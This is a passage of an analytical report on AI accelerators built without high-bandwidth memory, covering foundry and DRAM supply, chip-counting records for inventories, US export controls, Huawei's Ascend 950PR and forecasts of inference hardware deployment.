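The size of Groq's order is also in doubt. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, estimates that Groq 3 uses about 10,000 wafers a month and expects more than 15,000 a month in 2027. At 30 to 51 working chips per wafer, one month's 10,000 wafers would fill 1,200 to 2,000 LPX racks, whereas Kuo forecast 300 to 500 racks for all of 2026.

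The new monthly figures may reflect a mix-up of units, since they are very similar to earlier reports of Groq's whole order, which was put at 9,000 wafers, rising to 15,000. But 15,000 wafers a year is only 1,250 a month, which seems too little to help fill a major production line. If the monthly figure is right, the Samsung line must be able to process at least 20,000–25,000 wafers a month, because base dies leave only 40–50% of its capacity for everything else.

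The difference has little effect on how much Groq compute is in use at the end of 2026, because wafers that entered the factory in August take months to become working racks, but it matters a great deal for 2027. A full year at 10,000 wafers a month would produce 2.2 to 3.8 million H100e, several times the middle estimate for all HBM-free accelerators in data centres today, while 15,000 wafers in a year would produce 280,000 to 480,000 H100e.

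### Every kind of DRAM comes from the same factories

The three HBM makers also produce GDDR, LPDDR and DDR5. According to the Commercial Times report, a gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and a gigabyte of GDDR7 takes 1.7 times as much. The report has no figure for LPDDR, but a multiplier of 1 is a reasonable assumption because LPDDR is a fairly ordinary form of DRAM.

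TrendForce's own research, *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), suggests a lower number for HBM, about 2.9 times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM. It puts HBM at 22% of DRAM wafers but only 9% of the bits at the end of 2026, which leaves other DRAM with 78% of the wafers and 91% of the bits.

The table shows how much DRAM capacity each chip needs for its arithmetic, using both multipliers for HBM:

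| Hardware | DRAM | Equivalent in standard DRAM | H100e | Standard DRAM per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 163 GB | 0.5 | about 330 GB |
| Intel D-Series | 160 GB LPDDR5X | 160 GB | 0.66 | about 240 GB |
| CS-3 with its memory server | 6 TB DDR5 | 6 TB | 8 | about 750 GB |
| LPX rack | 12 TB DDR5 | 12 TB | 159 | about 75 GB |
| H100 | 80 GB HBM | 230–320 GB | 1 | 230–320 GB |
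| B300 | 288 GB HBM | 840–1,150 GB | 2.5 | 330–460 GB |
| Rubin | 288 GB HBM | 840–1,150 GB | 8.8 | 95–130 GB |

Graphics cards avoid the HBM shortage but save little or no DRAM. Per H100e, an RTX PRO needs about as much DRAM capacity as a B300, or somewhat less if the fourfold multiplier is right. It needs at least two and a half times as much as a Rubin GPU. Cerebras' system needs the most DRAM per H100e, although H100e doesn't account for the system's speed. The figures for Cerebras and LPX are also slightly high compared with the GPU figures because they include memory for host processors, which the GPU figures leave out.

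AI already takes much of the DRAM industry's output. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) cites IDC's December finding that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. The Commercial Times report had forecast that AI would use only about 20% of DRAM in 2026. The figures probably differ partly because IDC's covers flash storage and orders for future delivery, while the Commercial Times figure concentrates on fast memory such as HBM and GDDR7.

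Long contracts make it harder for new buyers to get memory. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes three-to-five-year agreements between memory makers and the largest AI and cloud companies. A startup that needs LPDDR in 2027 would have to compete with phone and PC makers for what remains.

The wafer capacity left for other DRAM is unlikely to grow much. TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise from 22% at the end of 2026 to 30% a year later, leaving 70% for other DRAM, down from 78%. If total capacity grows by 10–15%, the yearly rate in the Commercial Times report, capacity for other DRAM will change by −1% to +3%. Denser chips could still raise the number of gigabytes, but any large increase in GDDR7 or LPDDR for AI would have to come mostly from capacity used for other products.

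IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026, or nearly 180 million phones. At 8 GB each, those phones would have used 1.4 billion GB of memory, enough for 1.9 million Qualcomm cards. But that memory isn't unused, since phone makers are building fewer phones largely because other buyers have taken the memory or pushed up its price.

TrendForce calculates that a wafer of HBM has earned less than a wafer of DDR5 server memory since the first quarter of 2026, because HBM prices are fixed for a year at a time. Memory makers could respond by moving wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM, which would give makers of HBM-free chips more memory to buy and fewer rival accelerators to compete with. TrendForce instead expects memory makers to use the threat of such a move to raise HBM prices several-fold for 2027.

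### Substrates and power

Large processors also need a package substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the die to the main board. Its insulating layers are usually ABF, a film that few companies make. In a question on TSMC's October call, a Citigroup analyst listed ABF, HBM, advanced packaging and data-centre power as possible limits on AI chips. HBM-free GPUs need ABF as much as other GPUs do, so a shortage would affect them too, though the analyst's question doesn't show that there is one.

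For Cerebras, the equivalent risk is its custom power modules. A shortage of those could stop production even with plenty of wafers in stock.

Electricity is the most general limit. A wafer's worth of working H100s uses 21–36 kilowatts, the same number of RTX PRO cards uses 18–31, and a Cerebras processor uses 25–45, depending on the version. Turning an extra 10% of the world's 3–5 nm wafers into AI chips would require roughly 6–15 gigawatts of additional power every year, not counting cooling. That is 8 to 20 times the OpenAI contract.

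TSMC is less worried about power than Cerebras is. Its managers said in January that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier, and in October that TSMC had sent its own staff to check on data centres under construction in the US. Both companies could be right about their own business, because TSMC mostly serves chip designers whose customers have secured sites, while Cerebras runs much of its hardware itself and has had to find space quickly.

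### Later designs go back to advanced packaging

Several companies that avoided advanced packaging plan to use some form of it in their next products. Board wiring limits LPDDR's bandwidth, and SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so stacking memory on or beside the processor is the obvious way to increase both speed and capacity.

Qualcomm's version is called High Bandwidth Compute (HBC). It joins stacked DRAM to a small compute die, which does simple, memory-heavy calculations and sends only the results to the main processor. TechRadar's *Qualcomm High Bandwidth Compute aims to compete with High Bandwidth Flash* expects the first HBC product, the AI250, by mid-2027, with 768 GB of memory and 133 TB/s of bandwidth. On its *AI accelerators* page, Qualcomm gives this as 18 times the AI200's bandwidth and promises 54 times, or about 400 TB/s, for the next model, the AI300. The headline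 of Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm reveals HBC near-memory AI architecture, AI250 and AI350 accelerators* calls that model the AI350.

On these figures, an AI250 card would have nearly the bandwidth of a Groq 3 chip and about 1,500 times its memory. But Qualcomm describes the bandwidth as "effective", and much of it exists only between the DRAM and the compute die beneath it, so work that must run on the main processor won't get the full bandwidth.

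Sources disagree about how HBC is packaged. Jon Peddie Research's *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory* says that HBC sits on a standard organic substrate and needs no interposer. Lapedus, in *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies*, describes an AI chip and a DRAM stack side by side in a 2.5D package, the category that includes CoWoS. Qualcomm describes fused memory and compute dies, which fits Jon Peddie Research's account better. If that account is correct, the AI250 will still count as HBM-free.

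It would need a different scarce process, though. Counterpoint Research's *The trillion dollars bottleneck* says that Qualcomm stacks the DRAM by wafer-to-wafer bonding, in which a factory joins whole wafers before cutting them up. The factory can't remove a faulty die before bonding, so one bad layer can spoil a stack. If 95% of the dies worked and a stack had eight layers, only 66% of the stacks would be free of faults. Spare circuits can repair many of the faulty stacks, but a low yield would still waste DRAM that is already scarce.

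The startup d-Matrix also plans to stack DRAM on the processor in Raptor, the successor to its Corsair card. Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on its wafer in the CS-6, and has reportedly looked at stacking extra SRAM. Groq's LP40 is expected to use a form of CoWoS. If all these products arrive as planned, graphics cards will be the main HBM-free accelerators that still use conventional packaging. An inventory that tracked only HBM and CoWoS would include the LP40 but could miss the others, so it would need to track bonding capacity too.

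### Which records could count these chips

A government or treaty body that wanted to count HBM-free accelerators could start from four kinds of record:

| Record | Most useful for | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry wafers by customer and design | Cerebras, Groq and other single-purpose chips | Dies that fit both gaming and server cards, and the country where chips end up |
| Memory shipments by type and buyer | Large LPDDR cards, and GDDR7 bought for server cards | SRAM machines, whose DDR5 looks like any other server memory |
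| Server makers' sales | Graphics cards in new servers, with the buyer and location | Cards sold separately, resold servers and machines that companies build for themselves |
| Company filings | Revenue and large contracts at listed companies | Unit numbers, private companies and chips made for a company's own use |

Foundry records would be the most precise for SRAM designs. If TSMC reported 10,000 wafers for Cerebras, inspectors would know that the company could build at most 10,000 processors, or about 80,000 H100e at CS-3 speed. Samsung's records would show whether Groq's wafer figure is monthly or yearly. Foundries hold these records, but TSMC publishes far less detail. It divides revenue by process and by broad market, such as smartphones or high-performance computing, and the high-performance computing category includes ordinary server processors.

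Outside estimates are too rough to replace foundry records. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025 differ by about 93,000 wafers, or 8%. That difference is three times the number of wafers in the OpenAI contract, so inspectors couldn't find a company of Cerebras' size by subtracting known customers' wafers from either total. The records would also have to cover older processes, since Corsair uses 6 nm and Groq's first chip used 14 nm.

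Total memory shipments are even less revealing. Ten thousand AI200 cards would contain 7.7 million GB of LPDDR, less than 0.1% of the amount in a year's phones, assuming 8 GB per phone. Sales to named buyers would be much more useful, and the new long-term contracts should make them easier to trace. The RTX PRO 6000 uses 3 GB GDDR7 chips, while the RTX 5090 gaming card uses 2 GB chips, so shipments of 3 GB chips would be a better clue than total GDDR7 shipments, at least until Nvidia puts them in more of its gaming products.

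Unlike foundries and memory makers, server makers know how many cards they installed and where they sent them. Their records may be the best source on graphics cards for a national inventory. The inventory would still need other sources, because these records wouldn't cover Meta's in-house chips, Cerebras' machines or gaming cards that operators install themselves.

Filings are easy to get, and auditors check the revenue in them, but estimating the number of chips from that revenue requires assuming a price. For Cerebras, the resulting estimates varied by more than a factor of three. Nvidia's filings don't report revenue from its graphics cards separately.

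Inspectors could get around many of these gaps by comparing records from different stages of production, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. Suppose TSMC delivered enough wafers for 1 million working graphics dies, and Nvidia accounted for 800,000 in gaming and workstation cards, 150,000 in server cards and 20,000 in stock. The remaining 30,000 dies could make 15,000 H100e of server cards, and Nvidia would have to explain where they went. The method works only if inspectors know the yield well, because an error of three percentage points in the share of working dies could hide all 30,000.

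A treaty body would also need cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea, where TSMC and Samsung make most of these dies. A country without its own foundries could count imported servers and inspect data centres, but it would have no independent way to check how many chips had been made.

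## The Chinese case: what happens when HBM is cut off

China is the closest thing to a test of what chip designers do when they lose access to HBM. In December 2024 the US government banned companies from selling HBM to China without a licence, but Chinese factories could still make processors and ordinary DRAM. Chinese companies therefore had a stronger reason than anyone else to build accelerators without HBM.

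### The December 2024 controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, announced the HBM rule on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the rule covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" (bandwidth divided by the area the memory takes up) of more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre.

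An HBM stack measuring 11 by 11 millimetres crosses this limit at 242 GB per second. The stacks in Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's leading AI chip in 2025, each provide about 400 GB per second, or 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre. A GDDR7 chip on an RTX PRO card provides about 100 GB per second from a package of roughly 170 square millimetres, or 0.6 GB per second per square millimetre.

The controls took time to affect production because Chinese companies had expected them and stockpiled HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that China bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month before compliance began. Chinese companies could also lawfully get more, because the controls did not cover HBM already built into a finished AI chip (Grunewald and Akula, 2026, *High-Bandwidth Memory*).

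### What the HBM count predicted

Analysts used these stocks to calculate how many accelerators China could make:

accelerators ≤ HBM stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

The Ascend 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips before any losses. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to produce 805,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025, although they thought it would have enough logic dies for 1.175 million.

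For 2026, they expected the stockpile to be gone and Chinese factories to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for only 250,000–300,000 chips. With unlimited HBM, they thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips.

Later estimates of Chinese HBM production differ widely. Grunewald and Akula expected enough HBM for about 600,000 chips in 2026, based on 7 million units, a 70% yield and eight stacks per chip. They call the units "dies", but the calculation works only if each one is a complete stack. Epoch AI expects enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 Huawei chips of a newer type that needs four stacks each. At an 80% packaging yield, those chips would use about 1.2 million stacks.

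Timing may explain part of the disagreement. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, will increase its HBM capacity from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. On that assumption, much of the new capacity comes too late for chips made in 2026.

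Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output is far higher than any of these figures, at 1.5 million chips in 2026:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.4 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM, mostly Chinese | 320,000 | 160,000 | 1.3 |
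| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.9 |

Some of the foreign HBM reached China in breach of the controls.

Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Leftover HBM explains part of their error, but the 950PR explains the largest part, because a count of HBM stacks would miss it. Without the 950PR, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 500,000 H100e, slightly below Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure could be between 450,000 and 620,000, so output of HBM chips may have risen or fallen a little, but the 950PR accounts for most or all of Huawei's growth.

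### The memory in the Ascend 950PR

That conclusion depends on whether the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, is HBM. Huawei's September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), describes it as a proprietary "low-cost HBM", and Tom's Hardware also calls it HBM. If the description is accurate, Huawei found a new supply of HBM rather than designing a chip without it.

Other evidence points to ordinary DRAM. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that the 950PR uses "traditional DDR memory" and that a more expensive version has HBM. Epoch AI examined a purported photograph of the chip in which the memory modules sit too far from the processor to be HBM. It also notes that Huawei was mass-producing the chip in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

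The 950PR's specifications also fit LPDDR better. It has 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, or 12.5 GB/s per gigabyte of memory. That ratio is 25 for the 910C and 28 for the 950DT, which both use HBM. It is about 9 for Intel's LPDDR card and about 17 for the RTX PRO, which uses GDDR7. If its memory ran at the same speed per wire as Intel's, the 950PR would need about 1,330 data wires, slightly more than the 1,280 on Intel's card.

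The 950PR is probably HBM-free, but a teardown could still show otherwise. The photograph may not be genuine, Epoch AI thinks CXMT could have designed a custom memory that falls between the two types, and TrendForce reports that Huawei hasn't disclosed where or how the memory is made.

Its package is also more complicated than a graphics card's. The photograph shows two compute dies side by side, with what appear to be separate dies for input and output. Huawei probably needs some form of advanced packaging to join them, though not TSMC's CoWoS.

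### How useful the 950PR is

Huawei's 950PR should be able to decode at roughly half the H100's rate if the software is equally good, because it has about half the H100's speed in both arithmetic and memory. Its dense 8-bit rate is 1,000 trillion operations per second, which gives it a balance point of 625 operations per byte, close to the H100's 590. Patel and colleagues dismissed GDDR and LPDDR as unsuitable for serving leading models at large scale. Huawei partly agrees, since it sells the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT for decode and training.

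The 950PR's main advantage over a graphics card is its faster links to other chips. Epoch AI compares it to the RTX PRO 6000, which has almost the same arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth. The RTX PRO 6000 exchanges data over PCIe at 128 GB per second, counting both directions, while Huawei advertises 2,000 GB per second for the 950PR. An accelerator without HBM can therefore have fast links, even though Nvidia's graphics cards don't.

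Buyers may get somewhat less than the 950PR's headline specifications. Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which is based on that chip, has 112 GB of memory and performs 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second instead of the headline 2,000. If its 8-bit rate is half its 4-bit rate, each card is worth 0.39 H100e, and 750,000 cards would total about 300,000 H100e instead of 380,000.

Even the lower figure would make the 950PR the largest single source of HBM-free compute in data centres. The middle estimate for other companies at the end of 2026 was about 610,000 H100e. Adding 380,000 would raise the HBM-free share of the world's stock from 1.2% to about 2%. However, the 750,000 units come from a plan described by unnamed sources in March, and large shipments were due to start only in the second half of the year, so the number installed by December could be much lower.

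### Which HBM-free chips the US rules cover

US rules also restrict finished chips, whatever memory they use. Since October 2023, they have relied on two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = dense operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The exporter uses the precision that gives the highest TPP. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China, or in some cases advance notice to BIS, if it meets any of these conditions:

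- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

The density tests stop designers from avoiding the first limit by selling several small, efficient chips instead of one large one. In January 2026 BIS added a test of memory bandwidth. It now considers licences for China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. If a chip reaches either limit, BIS presumes it will refuse the licence.

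| Chip | TPP calculation | TPP | Performance density | DRAM bandwidth | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 733 × 8 | 5,864 | 9.6 (609 mm²) | 864 GB/s | Licence, case by case |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1,000 × 8 | about 8,000 | 10.7 (750 mm²) | 1,597 GB/s | Licence, case by case |
| Groq 3 | 1,230 × 8 | about 9,800 | Not needed | 12.5 GB/s at most | Licence, case by case |
| WSE-3 | 15,600 × 16 | about 250,000 | 5.4 (46,225 mm²) | 150 GB/s at most | Licence, presumed refusal |

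All four need a licence because their TPP exceeds 4,800, so leaving out HBM doesn't exempt a fast chip. The DRAM figures for Groq 3 and the WSE-3 are the speeds of the links to their external memory. A later rule change could alter any of these results.

The memory test works poorly for SRAM chips because it counts only DRAM bandwidth. It leaves out the 150,000 GB per second at which Groq 3 reads its SRAM, which is 23 times the limit. The rule treats the WSE-3's whole wafer as one chip, which puts it over the separate limit of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP). A rack of 256 Groq chips has ten times the wafer's TPP, but each chip is far below that limit.

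### The graphics-memory cards Nvidia made for China

Nvidia designed the L20 to fit under the October 2023 limits. It has the same 48 GB of GDDR6 and bandwidth as the L40S, but Nvidia cut its 8-bit rate from 733 trillion operations per second to 239. That gives a TPP of 1,912 and a performance density of 3.14, just under the limit of 3.2. The cut slows decode only slightly, because decode depends mostly on bandwidth.

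Nvidia also offered China the H20, which has HBM and fast memory but slow arithmetic. Its TPP of 2,368 was low enough to avoid the same limits. Analysts put H20 shipments in 2024 at about 1 million, worth more than $12 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia doesn't publish L20 sales. If they reached $2 billion at an assumed $4,000 per card, that would be 500,000 cards, or 60,000 H100e, compared with 150,000 H100e for the H20s. Chinese companies clearly bought HBM on a large scale while they could legally buy a chip that contained it.

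In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia then prepared the RTX Pro 6000D, a version of its newest server card that uses graphics memory, with 17% fewer cores and 14% less memory, according to Wccftech. Reuters reported its memory bandwidth as 1,398 GB per second, just below a limit of 1,400.

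JPMorgan forecast production of about 1.5 million of the cards in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley forecast about 2 million. If Nvidia used the same 750-square-millimetre die and sold the card for data centres, the TPP rules would have capped its 8-bit rate at 300 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 H100e. The 1.5 million cards would therefore have added at most 230,000 H100e.

Those sales probably never happened. In September 2025, Reuters reported that large Chinese technology companies had shown little interest because they thought the card was too expensive for its performance. A day later, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. We can't know how many they would have bought without that instruction, but demand already looked weak.

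Meanwhile, the US government became more willing to let China buy accelerators with HBM. It agreed to license the H20 again in the summer of 2025 and later moved to allow sales of the faster H200. BNN Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Chinese authorities had also approved the H200, although it was unclear when the chips would arrive. The prospect of buying accelerators with HBM gave Chinese companies less reason to settle for ones with graphics memory.

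### Other Chinese chips without HBM

Several Chinese designers used ordinary memory before the controls. Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo card has 96 GB of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, with a bandwidth of 408 GB per second. It performs 280 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.14 H100e. Running a 70 GB dense model, it could produce fewer than six tokens per second for one user, so it is better suited to small models and image recognition.

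Cambricon, another large Chinese designer, switched from phone memory (LPDDR5) in its Siyuan 370 to HBM in its newer Siyuan 590, much as Meta did with its own chips. But Cambricon launched the 590 in 2023, before the US restricted HBM, so its choice doesn't show what a Chinese designer would do in a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of the 590 in 2025 and considers its older chips a negligible part of the stock.

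Moore Threads sells the MTT S4000, a card with 48 GB of GDDR6 and about 0.1 H100e of compute. The company reported revenue of 438 million yuan in 2024 and 702 million in the first half of 2025 in its prospectus. Even if all of that revenue had come from S4000 cards at an assumed 40,000 yuan each, the company would have sold about 28,500 cards, or roughly 2,900 H100e. That is less than 1% of the compute in Huawei's planned 950PR shipments. The 950PR seems to be the only HBM-free chip from a Chinese designer that exists in large numbers.

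### Why Huawei made the 950PR and why companies bought it

The HBM shortage is the best explanation for Huawei's decision to make the chip. The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, so Huawei could sell some of its dies with easily available DRAM and keep its scarce HBM for the rest. About 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from DDR and LPDDR, according to Wang and colleagues. The 750,000 chips need 96 million GB of DRAM, less than 3% of CXMT's yearly output if it makes 9% of a world total of 40 billion GB.

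The shortage is a weaker explanation for why customers wanted the chip. Large Chinese companies had been reluctant to buy the 910C, even though it has HBM and twice the bandwidth. According to BNN Bloomberg's sources, these companies preferred the 950PR because it responded faster and worked better with software written for Nvidia's CUDA system. Demand then jumped when DeepSeek released its V4 model, which runs on the chip, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). The Information had already reported orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for hundreds of thousands of units.

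Politics also limited buyers' choice, since US controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China and Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese ones. We therefore can't tell from the 950PR's sales how it would do against an H200 or B300 that customers could freely buy. Huawei planned to charge about 70,000 yuan for the version with HBM and 50,000 for the one without, which suggests that buyers still valued HBM.

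By September 2026, TrendForce put the 950PR's price at more than 80,000 yuan and the 910C's at more than 110,000, or about 160,000 yuan per H100e for the 950PR and 140,000 for the 910C. Customers who gave up HBM by choosing the 950PR therefore paid more per unit of compute, though they may have been paying for better software and support for 4-bit and 8-bit formats.

The evidence fits the view that accelerators without HBM are a temporary and partial substitute for those with it. In 2025 China relied mostly on its HBM stockpile and made fewer accelerators than its logic factories could have supported. In 2026 about half of Huawei's chips used no HBM, which kept its output growing but did not bring it close to Nvidia's. The 950PR's 380,000 H100e is less than 2% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship that year.

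Huawei doesn't seem to regard ordinary DRAM as a long-term replacement for HBM. Epoch AI finds no sign of such a switch in the specifications for future Ascend chips through 2029. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei has designed HBM with twice the data-pin density of its rivals' current products. CXMT has begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the type used in the B300.

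If memory was so easy to get, Huawei could in principle have planned several million 950PRs. Weak demand is an unlikely reason for planning fewer, given the price increases, although more expensive DRAM may account for some of those increases. The supply of compute dies is a more likely limit. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes them on its newest process, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei cut their size from about 665 to 400 square millimetres because larger dies would have had too many defects. Patel and colleagues' figure of 5 million chips assumed the older 910C design, so it may greatly overstate how many 950 dies SMIC could make.

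## Forecasts: how far the share could grow with inference demand

HBM-free accelerators supply roughly 1–2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. Several companies plan much larger deployments by 2028, but production of chips with HBM is growing quickly too. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, HBM-free compute has to grow more than sixfold in two years to keep its share.

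### Reasons to expect growth

HBM-free chips are mainly useful for inference, which is growing faster than training. Cerebras's prospectus cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that spending on training hardware and the kinds of inference Cerebras can serve will rise from $251 billion in 2025 to $672 billion in 2029, with inference growing more than twice as fast as training. The forecast covers the whole market, so most of the money could still go to chips with HBM.

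TrendForce's *Inference Economy Arrives* (2026) explains why this growth could favour specialised chips. A company trains a model only occasionally but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. Lower inference costs therefore add directly to the company's profits, which makes a chip that only runs inference easier to justify.

Some customers also pay more for speed. In the keynote in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Jensen Huang predicted that AI companies would sell tokens in tiers, from a free service to $3, $6, $45 and perhaps $150 per million tokens. At the top price, 50 million tokens a day for one researcher would cost $7,500, or almost $2 million over 250 working days. Huang thought a research team would pay this without hesitation. Customers have actually paid Anthropic's sixfold price for its fast mode, which is better evidence than a prediction, but it doesn't show how many would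 pay for the top tier.

Splitting inference between different chips should make SRAM machines more productive. Cerebras (2026) says that pairing its wafers with AMD's GPUs increases throughput up to fivefold, and in August it expected the combined system to enter production by the end of the year. The GPUs do part of the work, so the gain doesn't come from the wafers alone.

### Plans and their status

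Nvidia recommends its Groq 3 LPX racks for only some customers. Huang said a customer who mostly needs high throughput should buy only Vera Rubin racks, which use HBM. For a company with a lot of coding and other high-value work, he would "add Groq to maybe 25%" of the data centre. He may have meant giving LPX a quarter of the space, or adding some LPX racks to a quarter of the Rubin racks, which could require far fewer LPX racks.

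Two more generations of Groq chips are due by 2028. According to ServeTheHome, the LP35 will add Nvidia's 4-bit number format in 2027, and the LP40 will add NVLink in 2028. With 4-bit weights, a trillion-parameter model would fill about four LPX racks instead of eight, if SRAM per chip stays the same. The LP40 is also expected to use CoWoS, so limited packaging capacity would constrain its production.

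Cerebras has the largest firm order for stand-alone machines. According to its prospectus, it expects to install the 750 megawatts OpenAI ordered between 2026 and 2028. OpenAI can buy another 1.25 gigawatts for installation by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts, or about 700,000 H100e.

OpenAI has a strong incentive to use that option. Cerebras gave it the right to buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing, but OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts. The full 33.4 million would be worth $6.2 billion at Cerebras' offering price. But OpenAI can cancel some or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers late, and Cerebras is still looking for data-centre space.

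Even 2 gigawatts would be a small part of the 26 gigawatts that OpenAI has contracted from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Little of the hardware in such announcements exists yet. Of the roughly 2 million Nvidia Grace-Blackwell GPUs that Air Street Press tracks in announced projects, data centres had installed fewer than 5% by July 2026.

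Cerebras has also signed agreements with three large cloud companies, but their size is unclear:

- **Amazon.** MarketBeat (2026) reports that Amazon had signed a definitive agreement by June to put Cerebras machines in its data centres. It starts with a multi-year lease. Amazon also received rights to buy Cerebras shares, which depend mainly on purchases "substantially beyond" that lease, so the first deployment may be modest. Cerebras expects the service to start in early 2027.
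- **Microsoft.** Cerebras announced this agreement in November 2026 with few details. According to Wheatley, Cerebras expects to receive revenue from it in the first quarter of 2027.
- **Oracle.** Wheatley mentions a recent deal with Oracle but gives no size.

Wheatley notes that Cerebras' backlog rose by only about $1 billion in the third quarter, which suggests that the new deals are small. The Amazon and Oracle deals may be, but the backlog figure probably doesn't include Microsoft's order, because Microsoft signed about a month before the November announcement, after the quarter had ended.

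Qualcomm's main announced deployment is still Humain's 200 megawatts, and the announcement doesn't show how many cards Qualcomm has delivered.

### Competing forecasts

TrendForce expects general-purpose GPUs to remain dominant in training and in data centres that run many different models. It expects specialised chips to displace GPUs only in large, predictable inference jobs. Its main concern is that AI models change quickly and specialised chips are hard to adapt.

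That concern applies most to Taalas, which builds a model's weights into the chip. TrendForce reports that Taalas can turn a new model into a chip in about two months by changing two layers of the design. Groq and Cerebras can load a new model as software, and graphics cards can run almost anything a larger GPU can. For those chips, slow links and small memories are bigger problems than inflexibility.

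In *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), TechInsights expects more change than TrendForce does. It calls Groq 3 a sign of a "fundamental shift" in how inference uses memory. In the second part of the analysis, it argues that the Groq deal left Nvidia's rivals without a comparable way to speed up decode. Their options include working with Cerebras or putting processing inside the memory. AMD and Amazon have since chosen to work with Cerebras, and Qualcomm is developing memory that does some of the processing.

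Both forecasts could be right, because Nvidia could sell many LPX racks without selling fewer GPUs. SRAM chips would then change how data centres use HBM without necessarily reducing how much they buy.

Sceptics doubt that SRAM machines can keep up with larger models and longer conversations. Huang similarly said that Groq had limited success before the Nvidia deal because a large model and its KV caches took too many Groq chips. Pairing LPX with GPUs avoids this problem, but the system still needs HBM.

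HBM-free chips also benefit from the HBM shortage. Wheatley reports that Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman told analysts that long waits for GPUs and their higher cost were creating an opportunity to sell more hardware. TrendForce expects memory makers to devote more of their wafers to HBM in 2027, which may ease the shortage.

Cerebras' accounts offer only modest support for Feldman's claim. Reported hardware revenue fell 23% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, though it rose 17% before the accounting deduction for shares promised to customers. Cloud revenue nearly quadrupled in the same period, which suggests demand for fast inference is growing much faster than demand for Cerebras machines as a substitute for GPUs.

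Mentions in research papers also suggest that these chips remain a niche. Air Street Press projects that Groq will appear 264 times and Cerebras 242 times among about 49,000 mentions of AI chips in 2026 papers, or about 1% for the two together. Mentions of Groq are up 49% in a year and mentions of Cerebras are up 8%. However, papers are a poor guide to commercial inference, and many papers that use startups' chips have authors from the chip company.

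### Paired and stand-alone systems

How much HBM-free chips add to supply depends on how companies use them, although forecasts often count them all as extra supply. A server of graphics cards or a group of Cerebras wafers can run a model by itself, so it adds capacity even if no more HBM is available. An LPX rack serving a large model usually needs Rubin GPUs. If HBM supply limits the number of Rubin GPUs, more LPX racks can't raise the number of complete systems, but they can help each GPU produce more tokens.

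The size of that gain depends on how fast each user receives tokens. LPX saves the GPUs the bandwidth they would otherwise spend on reading expert weights. If bandwidth is the only limit, then:

output with LPX ÷ output without LPX = 1 ÷ ( 1 − W × s ÷ B )

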